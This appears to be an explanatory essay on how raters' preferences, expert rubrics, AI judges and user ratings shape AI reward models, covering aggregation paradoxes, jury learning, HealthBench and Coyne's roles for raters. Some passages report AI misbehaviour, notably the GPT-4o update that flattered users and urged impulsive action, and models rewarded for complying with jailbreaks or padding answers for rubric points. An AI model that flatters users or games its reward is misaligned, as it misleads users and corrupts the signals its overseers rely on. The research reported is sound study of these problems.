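In a vote between three answers, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda count (the most pairwise votes in total) because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.31 higher than A, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Including C, a weak answer that resembles B, has changed what every user will receive.

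Raters who know this could exploit it. If the 60% who favour A falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have this incentive to misreport their preferences. Hired raters have less reason to do so, since they probably care more about passing the developer's checks than about what the assistant tells people with headaches.

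Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if hidden context affects every answer in the same random way, independently of the others, and small differences between answers can still affect the vote. Ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions, but differences in need usually don't, because they change the value of some answers more than others. In the table above, A's value varies from 0 to 1.0 between users, while B's varies only from 0.9 to 1.0.

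They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average value users could lose as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value users get. In the headache example it is 0.94 / 0.60, or about 1.6.

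In one mathematical model of these judgements, people sometimes choose the answer that is worse for them, and a number *β* describes how closely their choices follow their interests. If *β* is 5, someone for whom one answer is worth 1 and the other 0 chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 in some situation, meaning that users get at most about 40% of the value they could have had.

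RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Developers normally keep the trained assistant fairly close to the original model, and under that constraint its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a way of answering that no other permitted way would beat in head-to-head votes, and its distortion stays at about *β*/2, the best possible guarantee. These worst-case figures don't measure how much ordinary users lose. In the headache example, Nash learning without the constraint to stay close to the original model would also give everyone A, because A wins every vote.

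### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a spread, and the other assigns a probability to each of several possible scores. Both can learn from ordinary comparisons.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When a model is trained on both sets, nothing in its input shows which instruction applied to a given label. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into misbehaving, and how often its scores matched raters' choices about helpfulness.

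| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, using a low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the score that the model predicts the answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. An answer with both favourable and unfavourable labels does badly under this rule. Predicting a range helped only when the researchers used it cautiously. Anthropic also knew which instruction each rater had followed, so it could have trained two separate models. The method is more useful when nobody has recorded the context, for example when raters understand "helpful" differently.

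A low score protects people from answers that would be bad for them, but it also favours bland answers. The predicted ranges may also be unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, similar models were only modestly better than guessing at spotting pairs that raters disagreed about.

Fang and colleagues identify one reason. If a model doubles every average score and every spread, it predicts exactly the same votes, so comparisons can't show which version is right. They solve this with two extra labels per answer, recording whether it passes a low threshold and a high one, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people who say yes to each. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, then

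spread = 1 / (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and average = spread × *z*₁.

Suppose people's scores for an answer are normally distributed, with scores above 0 meaning acceptable and scores above 1 meaning good. If 90% of people find one answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its average score is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.78. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 40% find it good, its average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.97. The first answer would win about 59% of comparisons, but those votes alone wouldn't show that 40% of people find the second answer unacceptable, compared with 10% for the first.

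This method improved both the reward models and the assistants trained with them on four datasets where preferences diverge. But the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, because existing datasets rarely include them. Developers who want to know what users find acceptable would have to ask people.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape for a divided population, because it has only one peak. If A is worth 1.0 to some people and 0 to the rest, an average of 0.6 matches no one's view. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict several peaks. The model did this more often for answers that raters disagreed about.

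Another option is to train several reward models without combining them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set in which the share of models that favour an answer matches the share of raters who do. Each model is then used to train a separate assistant, so 60% of the assistants would recommend remedies and 40% would give warnings and ask questions. Finding such a set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The proposal also leaves open which assistant a particular user should get.

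### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose judgements count. Its system learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their labels and combines them. It then reports the median jury's result and how often other juries would have decided differently.

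The researchers tested it on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual raters' labels were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same label for everyone.

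Jury learning requires a record of who made each label, and several labels from each person. Everyone in this dataset had rated at least 20 comments. It also requires a record of any characteristic the developer wants to use to choose jurors. For the headache question, a developer might want half the jurors to be people who work in kitchens and garages, but few datasets would allow it. The system also doesn't let developers include a group on the jury if it has too few raters.

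The median protects the result from bad predictions about a few jurors, but not from a mistake that affects most of them. This matters for groups the model has little data on. In later tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic details barely helped predict the labels of raters who weren't in the training data.

Even a well-chosen jury returns one verdict for everybody. It can change from topic to topic, but the 40% who need B still get A if most jurors prefer A. Gordon and colleagues also tested juries only on toxicity. A platform usually has to make a single decision about each comment, but an assistant can give different people different answers.

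### Protecting the worst-off group

Gölz and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) for the argument that RLHF may ignore minorities. Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the reward of whichever group does worst. In the headache example, the worst-off group gets 0 from A and 0.9 from B, so this rule chooses B if the assistant has to give everyone the same answer.

The rule would still choose B if only 1% of users needed it, giving the other 99% a slightly worse answer. The average value of A would then be 0.99, compared with 0.90 for B. A has the higher average whenever fewer than one in eleven users need B. Many people would still choose B if the 1% had a dangerous illness, but probably not if they merely disliked lists. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

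The developer must also know the groups, or infer them from the votes, and then compare how well off they are. Votes between pairs of answers don't put the groups on a common scale. Adding ten to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted votes unchanged but could stop it from counting as the worst off. A group's scores may also be further apart because its members choose more consistently, rather than because they need more. Labels such as "acceptable" would help if every group meant the same thing by them.

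### A reward model for each person

A personal reward model avoids much of this by predicting what one user wants. If it had data showing that a user worked in a garage and had already tried painkillers, it could score B higher for that user and A higher for an office worker. Getting enough data about each person is difficult.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tried a modest form of personalisation with Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset in which many people rated several conversations each. They found that raters differed most over whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers adjusted a shared model to each person's taste on this one feature. With 16 conversations per person, a standard measure of how well the model ranked preferences rose by 1.1%.

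That is a small gain, but the researchers deliberately limited what the model could adapt. Giving someone paragraphs instead of bullets is unlikely to harm them, but a model that also learned their politics might tell them only what they already believed.

A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Someone might choose A because they dislike being asked questions, or because a doctor has already ruled out anything serious. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that lets people correct the model's interpretation of their choices. A language model lists possible reasons for choosing each option, and the system groups these into about ten named qualities. After each choice, the person sees which preferences the system has inferred and can edit them.

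In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, focusing on the named qualities made predictions more accurate, and people's edits improved them further. The experiments didn't include chatbot answers, which look like a harder case. The named qualities captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers.

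People's general statements about what they want may be less useful than their corrections to particular choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's concrete feedback in other conversations was a better predictor of which AI responses they rewarded than their slider ratings of how important different qualities were. Adding the slider ratings to the feedback made the predictions worse.

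Personal models also can't correct for labels that come from someone other than the user. A model of Ana's choices would predict what Ana thinks strangers need, so a developer has to collect judgements from the users themselves. Even then, the model would learn what users like, which includes flattery.

### What reward models learn from raters

Researchers can check whether a reward model has learned what its raters were trying to teach it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. It compared versions of the model from before and after training on 160,800 pairs of conversations from Anthropic, and used GPT-4 Turbo to label each conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence.

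Training taught the model roughly what Anthropic intended. Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. But in 26% of pairs, the trained model still scored the answer the rater had rejected above the one the rater had chosen. This includes the 8% of pairs where the model had agreed with the rater before training.

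Revel and colleagues call this mismatch "alignment resistance", though the model wasn't necessarily wrong. If raters split 60–40 over a pair, a model that picks the majority's choice will contradict 40% of their labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had matched both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had missed both times. Some of the labels it missed may have been mistakes, or both models may have learned a similar idea of a good answer from similar text and missed something the raters saw.

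The model was also sensitive to tone. The researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%, and the reward model was more likely to switch to the rejected answer if the rewording made that answer sound more positive. The reward model can therefore score the advice a rater rejected above the advice they chose because the rejected advice sounds more cheerful.

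SEAL tests features that researchers chose in advance. Newer methods look for whatever distinguishes the answers that raters choose. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) turns a set of preference labels into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues train a small network to describe the difference between the two answers in each pair using a few of 32 features. They then have a language model put the features into words and measure how much each one changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

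| Source of the votes | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Anthropic's early data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
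| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The first row is a problem for Ben because a reward model trained on Anthropic's data could mark Answer B down for asking questions, even when the person's job and use of painkillers determine what they need. The raters may have been right to prefer direct advice in most of the conversations they saw, but the model can apply that preference to conversations where a question would help.

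The result for sustainability shows the same danger. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the answers brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The raters were probably not hostile to environmentalism in general, since about three-quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject when someone asks about it.

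These are correlations, so a feature that goes with winning may not be the reason for it. The features also captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict. But when the researchers checked 5,000 of the raters' written explanations, which the method had never used, 60.4% matched at least one feature the method had found in the same pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features.

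Such an audit can also identify labels to change. On Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tests. Overruling first-party labels is easy to defend when the requests endanger other people, but a developer could use the same method to reverse any preference it disliked.

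A reward model's scores also depend on what the model learned before it was trained on raters' labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that the difference in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. For models built on Qwen, 100,000 comparisons weren't enough to close the gap with either of the others. One pair of models, whose training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

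## Specialists, AI judges and users' own ratings as substitutes for raters

A developer that distrusts its raters' guesses can instead pay specialists such as doctors and lawyers to judge answers, have a language model judge them against written principles, or ask users to rate the answers they receive. Each option replaces the rater's idea of what the user needs with one from another source.

### How a rubric becomes a score

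Specialists' time is expensive, so developers often have them write rubrics instead of comparing answers one by one. For a medical question, a doctor lists what a good answer would contain, and a language model can then check any number of answers against the list.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, works this way. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for each one, worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is

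(points for all criteria the answer meets) / (total of the positive points available).

Suppose that Ana and Ben each wrote a rubric for the question about headaches after work. They agree on the criteria but not on the points:

| Criterion | Ana's points | Ben's points | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests things to try today | 10 | 5 | Answer A |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent help | 3 | 8 | Answer B |
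| Asks how often the person takes painkillers | 2 | 6 | Answer B |
| Recommends painkillers every day | −8 | −8 | Neither |

With Ana's points, Answer A scores 10/15, or 67%, and Answer B 33%. With Ben's points, A scores 5/19, or 26%, and B 74%. Even if GPT-4.1 checked every criterion perfectly, the winner would still depend on who set the points.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent rationale for ranking one criterion above another. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. This makes the priorities easier to trace, but the people who write guidelines don't know the user either.

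Physicians' criteria can also reward a response that doesn't give users what they asked for. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a prompt from someone who demands a final cause for their headache and refuses to give any more information. The rubric awards 5 points for expressing suitable uncertainty and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. An assistant made by the researchers' own company declined to name a cause, listed some possibilities and earned all 10 points. Most doctors would defend that response, since nobody can diagnose a headache from one sentence, but the user might well have clicked thumbs down.

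Rubrics are especially useful when one omission matters more than everything else in the answer. In another example, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and losing blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help immediately and deducts 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. The same assistant recommended fluids, which earned 7 points, but left out the call for help and a specific dose. It scored −3 out of a possible 25. Its detailed treatment plan might have impressed a general rater.

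Developers also use rubrics in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The assistant then learns to write whatever earns points. An extra sentence loses no points unless a criterion penalises it, so a rubric with many positive criteria favours long answers.

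Agnoli and colleagues' results show how demanding such rubrics can be. When they had GPT-4.1 grade Google's AI Overviews on HealthBench questions, the summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness. The summaries averaged 283 words, and the median rubric had 12 criteria. Some failures were serious. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. But a person who only wants to know whether to book an appointment may not need an answer that a physician would consider complete.

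### How often physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians, usually two per case, judge whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Chance could explain much of the agreement in the remaining 77.5%. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", two physicians who said "met" that often at random would agree about 65% of the time, which makes Cohen's kappa only about 0.36. The physicians were also judging criteria that somebody had already written, so the figures don't show whether they would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same points, which is what Ana and Ben disagreed about.

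A separate group of labels recorded what was uncertain about each prompt. Physicians disagreed in 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and in 13.4% where the medical evidence was unclear. When the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, disagreement rose to 28.0%. Medical training apparently helps physicians agree on how to respond when the evidence is unclear, but not when they don't know the user's situation and can't ask.

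These labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in the physicians' leniency explained little of the variation in their judgements, and working within their own specialty had no detectable effect. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent.

How often physicians agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared the judgments of two independent groups of physicians who used rubrics to assess models' answers to Chinese medical questions. The groups agreed poorly in 5.3% to 6.5% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The disputed answers often sounded plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency help. A physician can fill in the missing step from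 experience, but a worried patient may not.

### Where specialists and other people differ

In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians rejudged each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. The original preference labels came from Chatbot Arena's users and HelpSteer3's hired raters. Individual physicians matched the original labels 60% to 64% of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time on average.

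Physicians therefore see something in these answers that the original judges didn't, though they often disagree with each other. Some of the original labels probably rewarded medical errors. Others may have come from users who knew something the physicians didn't, such as that they had already tried the recommended treatment. The researchers took the physicians' majority vote as correct, which fixes the labels that rewarded errors but discards what the users knew.

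Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked more closely at what untrained people miss. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the writer's account of who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often offered another way to see the situation.

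Clinically trained annotators then looked for endorsement in a sample of the replies. A majority vote of lay raters found only 60% of the cases that both trained annotators had identified. Lay raters also considered the friend's and therapist's replies about equally helpful and desirable. They could tell that both were kind, but often didn't notice when a kind reply also took sides.

This is good evidence that training helps people recognise a particular behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what people need, because the judges hadn't written the posts and the researchers didn't find out what happened to the people who wrote them. Taking sides can inflame a quarrel, but someone whose manager really is bullying them may need to hear that they are right.

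### Qualities that rubrics miss

Specialists can often recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks, such as making a clause more favourable to a client. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for each task. Lawyers then scored some of it against rubrics that other lawyers had written and compared other pieces in pairs.

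The pairwise comparisons ranked the three levels in almost the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. The rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 and took the lawyers more than twice as long. AI graders showed the same pattern.

The gap between single judgements was smaller. A single pairwise comparison favoured the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, slightly above chance. With around 50 comparisons per task, even modest accuracy produces a nearly correct ranking. The result also depends on these particular rubrics and on prompts meant to produce better or worse work. Still, grading more answers with a rubric won't help if it omits what an experienced lawyer would notice. A pairwise choice can reflect those qualities, but it leaves no list of criteria that a client or another lawyer could challenge.

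Many developers now have language models draft the rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes criteria based on a reference answer and labels each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics from the physicians' preferred answers, then had two physicians revise and approve each one. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of revision.

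The project took 632 hours of physicians' time, or about five and a half minutes per question. If that covers the three preference judgements as well as the reviews, each step took around a minute. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers shown a language model's suggestions on an ambiguous task tended to lean towards them. Experts may be harder to sway, but a physician with only a minute might correct errors in a draft without asking whether it describes what the patient needs, and much of the description of that need would then come from GPT-5.1.

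### The market for specialists

The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' project earned $24 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on who had recruited them, though many worked for free. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports commercial rates of $150 an hour or more for highly qualified people, whom brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 recruit for companies including OpenAI and Meta. These workers include programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists, some of whom had lost other jobs.

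Well-paid rating work can still be insecure, and qualified raters don't always get to use their skills. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* interviews four freelance journalists. Khaleda Khan, who checked sources and corrected invented facts for xAI's chatbot Grok, found many of her skills useful, but her contract ended after six months. Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated videos and text for Meta, said he felt he wasn't "using journalism skills at all". Both earned more than they had in journalism, while the other two generally earned less. Feedback that a developer advertises as expert may therefore make little use of the raters' expertise.

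### Judging by written principles

A language model can judge far more answers than any group of specialists, and it can do so without a separate rubric for each question. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write a list of principles, the "constitution", about how the assistant should behave.
2. The assistant answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer according to a principle drawn from the list, and rewrites it. The developer trains the assistant on the rewritten answers.
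3. The retrained assistant writes two answers to each prompt. An AI judge reads them with one of the principles and estimates the probability that each is the better answer.
4. These probabilities take the place of raters' votes in training a reward model, which then trains the assistant in the usual way.

The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Anthropic's original version, AI judges supplied only the harmlessness labels, and people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

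If an AI judge gives Answer A a probability of 60%, that figure reflects one model's uncertainty and may be unrelated to how many users would want A. This differs from 60% of raters choosing A, where the other 40% may have pictured a different user.

People who write a principle also guess what users need, and their guess applies to every user. "Choose the answer a good friend would give" might favour Ana's remedies, while "choose the answer a careful doctor would give" might favour Ben's questions. Chi and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such wording can matter. Their instructions for the friend and the therapist differed by only a few words but pushed GPT-5.6 in opposite directions on whether to take the writer's side. The model was writing replies rather than judging them, but a judge has to interpret the same kinds of words.

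However carefully researchers phrase a principle, an AI judge relies on its training to interpret what the principle leaves unstated. Borgohain and Mariathas asked three models whether HealthBench criteria were mainly factual, procedural or matters of value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 91.2% as matters of value, GPT-5.2 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 70.6%. Judges with the same instructions could therefore classify the same criterion differently. If earlier raters helped to train a judge, their guesses about users can also influence its ratings.

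### How well AI judges agree with people

On some tasks, AI judges now agree with specialists about as well as specialists agree with each other. Agnoli and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 HealthBench examples using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it doesn't, so a judge can't score well by marking every criterion as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI judges agreed substantially with the clinically trained annotators about behaviour that lay raters often missed.

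Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of AI judges was slightly more reliable than clinicians. They warn against reading too much into such comparisons and suggest that the models were probably more consistent rather than better at judging. A judge that always makes the same mistake about users would also score as very reliable.

Yang and colleagues note that AI judges are also sensitive to an answer's length and its position on the page. Developers can detect position bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to deal with because some users do need more detail. Chi and colleagues used judges from companies other than the one whose model wrote the replies, since a model may favour writing like its own.

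AI judges are still sensitive to how their instructions are worded. Microsoft's researchers found that rephrasing the same instructions could greatly change GPT-4's agreement with people. Even small details can matter. The grading instructions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares an AI judge with clinicians, include a rule that if a criterion says "such as", an answer doesn't have to contain every example that follows. Without this rule, a judge might mark down an answer that names two warning signs of a serious headache because the criterion mentioned four.

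A judge may also award points for something that isn't in the answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this vacuous credit and tests for it by removing the evidence a criterion requires, then checking whether the judge still awards the point. For example, a developer could delete the warning signs from Answer B and see whether its safety score fell. If the score didn't fall, training on it would reward the assistant for sounding careful.

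### Raters who use AI

Some labels credited to humans may already come from AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said people were "let go for it all the time". Another showed 404 Media what they presented as a termination letter and said they had "needed a little boost".

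Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. According to one document, OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, but nobody has published how many used AI or how many labels this affected.

The reviewers who check contractors' work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. These signs may help them catch a critique written by a chatbot, but won't help them catch a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a while and then selects that answer. The reviewers' instructions forbid them to use detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious.

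Such labels undermine the checks on AI judges as well. Suppose an AI judge agrees with real raters on 70% of pairs, and 20% of the supposedly human labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time. The measured agreement is then

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 75%.

The judge appears to understand people better than it does, and the developer may use it to replace more of them.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Their labels were useless even without AI, but they doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Random choices would mostly average out, and one person picking the worst answers wouldn't change the results much.

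### Thumbs up, thumbs down

When users rate responses themselves, no stranger has to guess what they need, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can still go wrong. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to the model. The update flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Four days later the company began restoring the previous version.

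OpenAI says the reward signal it added from users' thumbs ratings is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But these ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company hasn't published how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem.

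OpenAI's tests before release missed the same problem. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". In this case, its staff's judgment was a better guide to what users needed than the users' ratings.

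In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person rates an answer moments after reading it, usually before trying the advice. Someone with recurring headaches might give a thumbs-up when told that their screen is the cause and the headaches are nothing serious. They would learn only later whether the answer was right, and few people would go back to change the rating.

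### Who clicks

Users leave most answers unrated, and those who do rate may differ from the rest. In an evaluation of rheumatology chatbots, *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, users rated 2,671 of 6,291 answers and liked 92.9% of those. Depending on how they would have rated the other 3,620, the share they liked could be anywhere from 39% to 97%. The most common complaint was that an answer was insufficient. Everyday users probably rate much less often than people taking part in an evaluation.

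A worse assistant can get better ratings if its satisfied users click more often. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with a plain assistant and 700 of 1,000 with a flattering one. Dissatisfied users of either click thumbs-down 5% of the time. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 2% of the time for the plain assistant but 6% for the flattering one, because it puts them in a better mood. The plain assistant gets 16 thumbs up and 10 down, or 62% positive. The flattering one gets 42 up and 15 down, or 74% positive. These numbers are invented, but a developer who saw only the clicks couldn't rule out this explanation for the flattering assistant's higher rating.

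Asking users in advance what they want wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI help with emails to what they chose. Among people comfortable with AI, the correlation was only 0.113. Among those who weren't, it was −0.550, so their choices tended to go against what they had said.

### Clues from what users do next

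Developers can also infer satisfaction from the rest of a conversation, which gives them evidence about users who never click a rating button. They can use a language model to check the user's next message for signs such as thanks, a correction, or the same request in different words. If the user replies "No, I meant the other file", the model marks the previous answer as a failure. The developer can then pair that answer with a later one the user accepted and label the later one as preferred.

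Inferring satisfaction from what users do next works best when they can quickly tell whether the assistant succeeded. Annotators of Alexa conversations matched users' ratings fairly well partly because they could hear what happened next, and a person whose alarm is set for the wrong time will usually say so. When users ask for advice, the same behaviour can mean opposite things. A user who stops writing may have solved the problem or given up, and one who asks five more questions may be fascinated or still confused. Users who write "thanks, that helps" do so before they know whether the advice works.

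Counting how often people come back has a similar flaw, since participants in the sycophancy experiments said they were more likely to return to the assistant that flattered them. The person or model interpreting these clues is again an outsider guessing what a user thought.

A developer could instead ask some users a week later whether the advice had worked. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, though it didn't explain how it would measure this. Many people wouldn't reply, and a headache may go away whatever the assistant recommended. To measure the effect of the advice, the developer would have to randomly give similar users different answers and compare how they were doing afterwards.

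## By what right raters speak for users

Contractors, doctors and the researchers who write principles for an AI judge all make decisions on behalf of users who never chose them. Predicting accurately what users want doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide for them, just as predicting a neighbour's vote perfectly wouldn't entitle anyone to cast it.

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto asks in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* why a developer should take notice of what raters choose. He distinguishes three possible roles for a rater: extension, evidence and authority.

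### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. A good rater chooses what the designers would have chosen. If the designers see a label and disagree with it, they have no reason to keep it, because it was only a prediction of their opinion.

In the evidence role, raters tell designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, even if they disagree with it.

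In the authority role, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. Coyne doubts that one rater could have this authority, but thinks a random or representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agreed to follow its decisions. One objection is that the developer hires the raters and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to decide.

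Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels, or agreement between raters | A single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A single verdict |
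| Evidence about community views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a representative, how would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

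Suppose 60% of raters choose Answer A, the quick remedies for the person with headaches. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, one side has misjudged what the designers would choose. If the question has a factual answer and each rater independently has a 60% chance of getting it right, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time, so the developer should keep the majority verdict. If the raters are reporting what the community prefers, the 60–40 split is the finding, and keeping only the majority answer would lose it. If the raters have the authority to decide, A has won a vote, and the losing side may win on another question.

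### Clashes between roles

Coyne thinks raters cannot both speak for the public and be an extension of the designers. Representatives of the public have to be independent of the designers, and raters lose that independence if the designers choose them for their agreement, train them with worked examples and overrule them when they differ.

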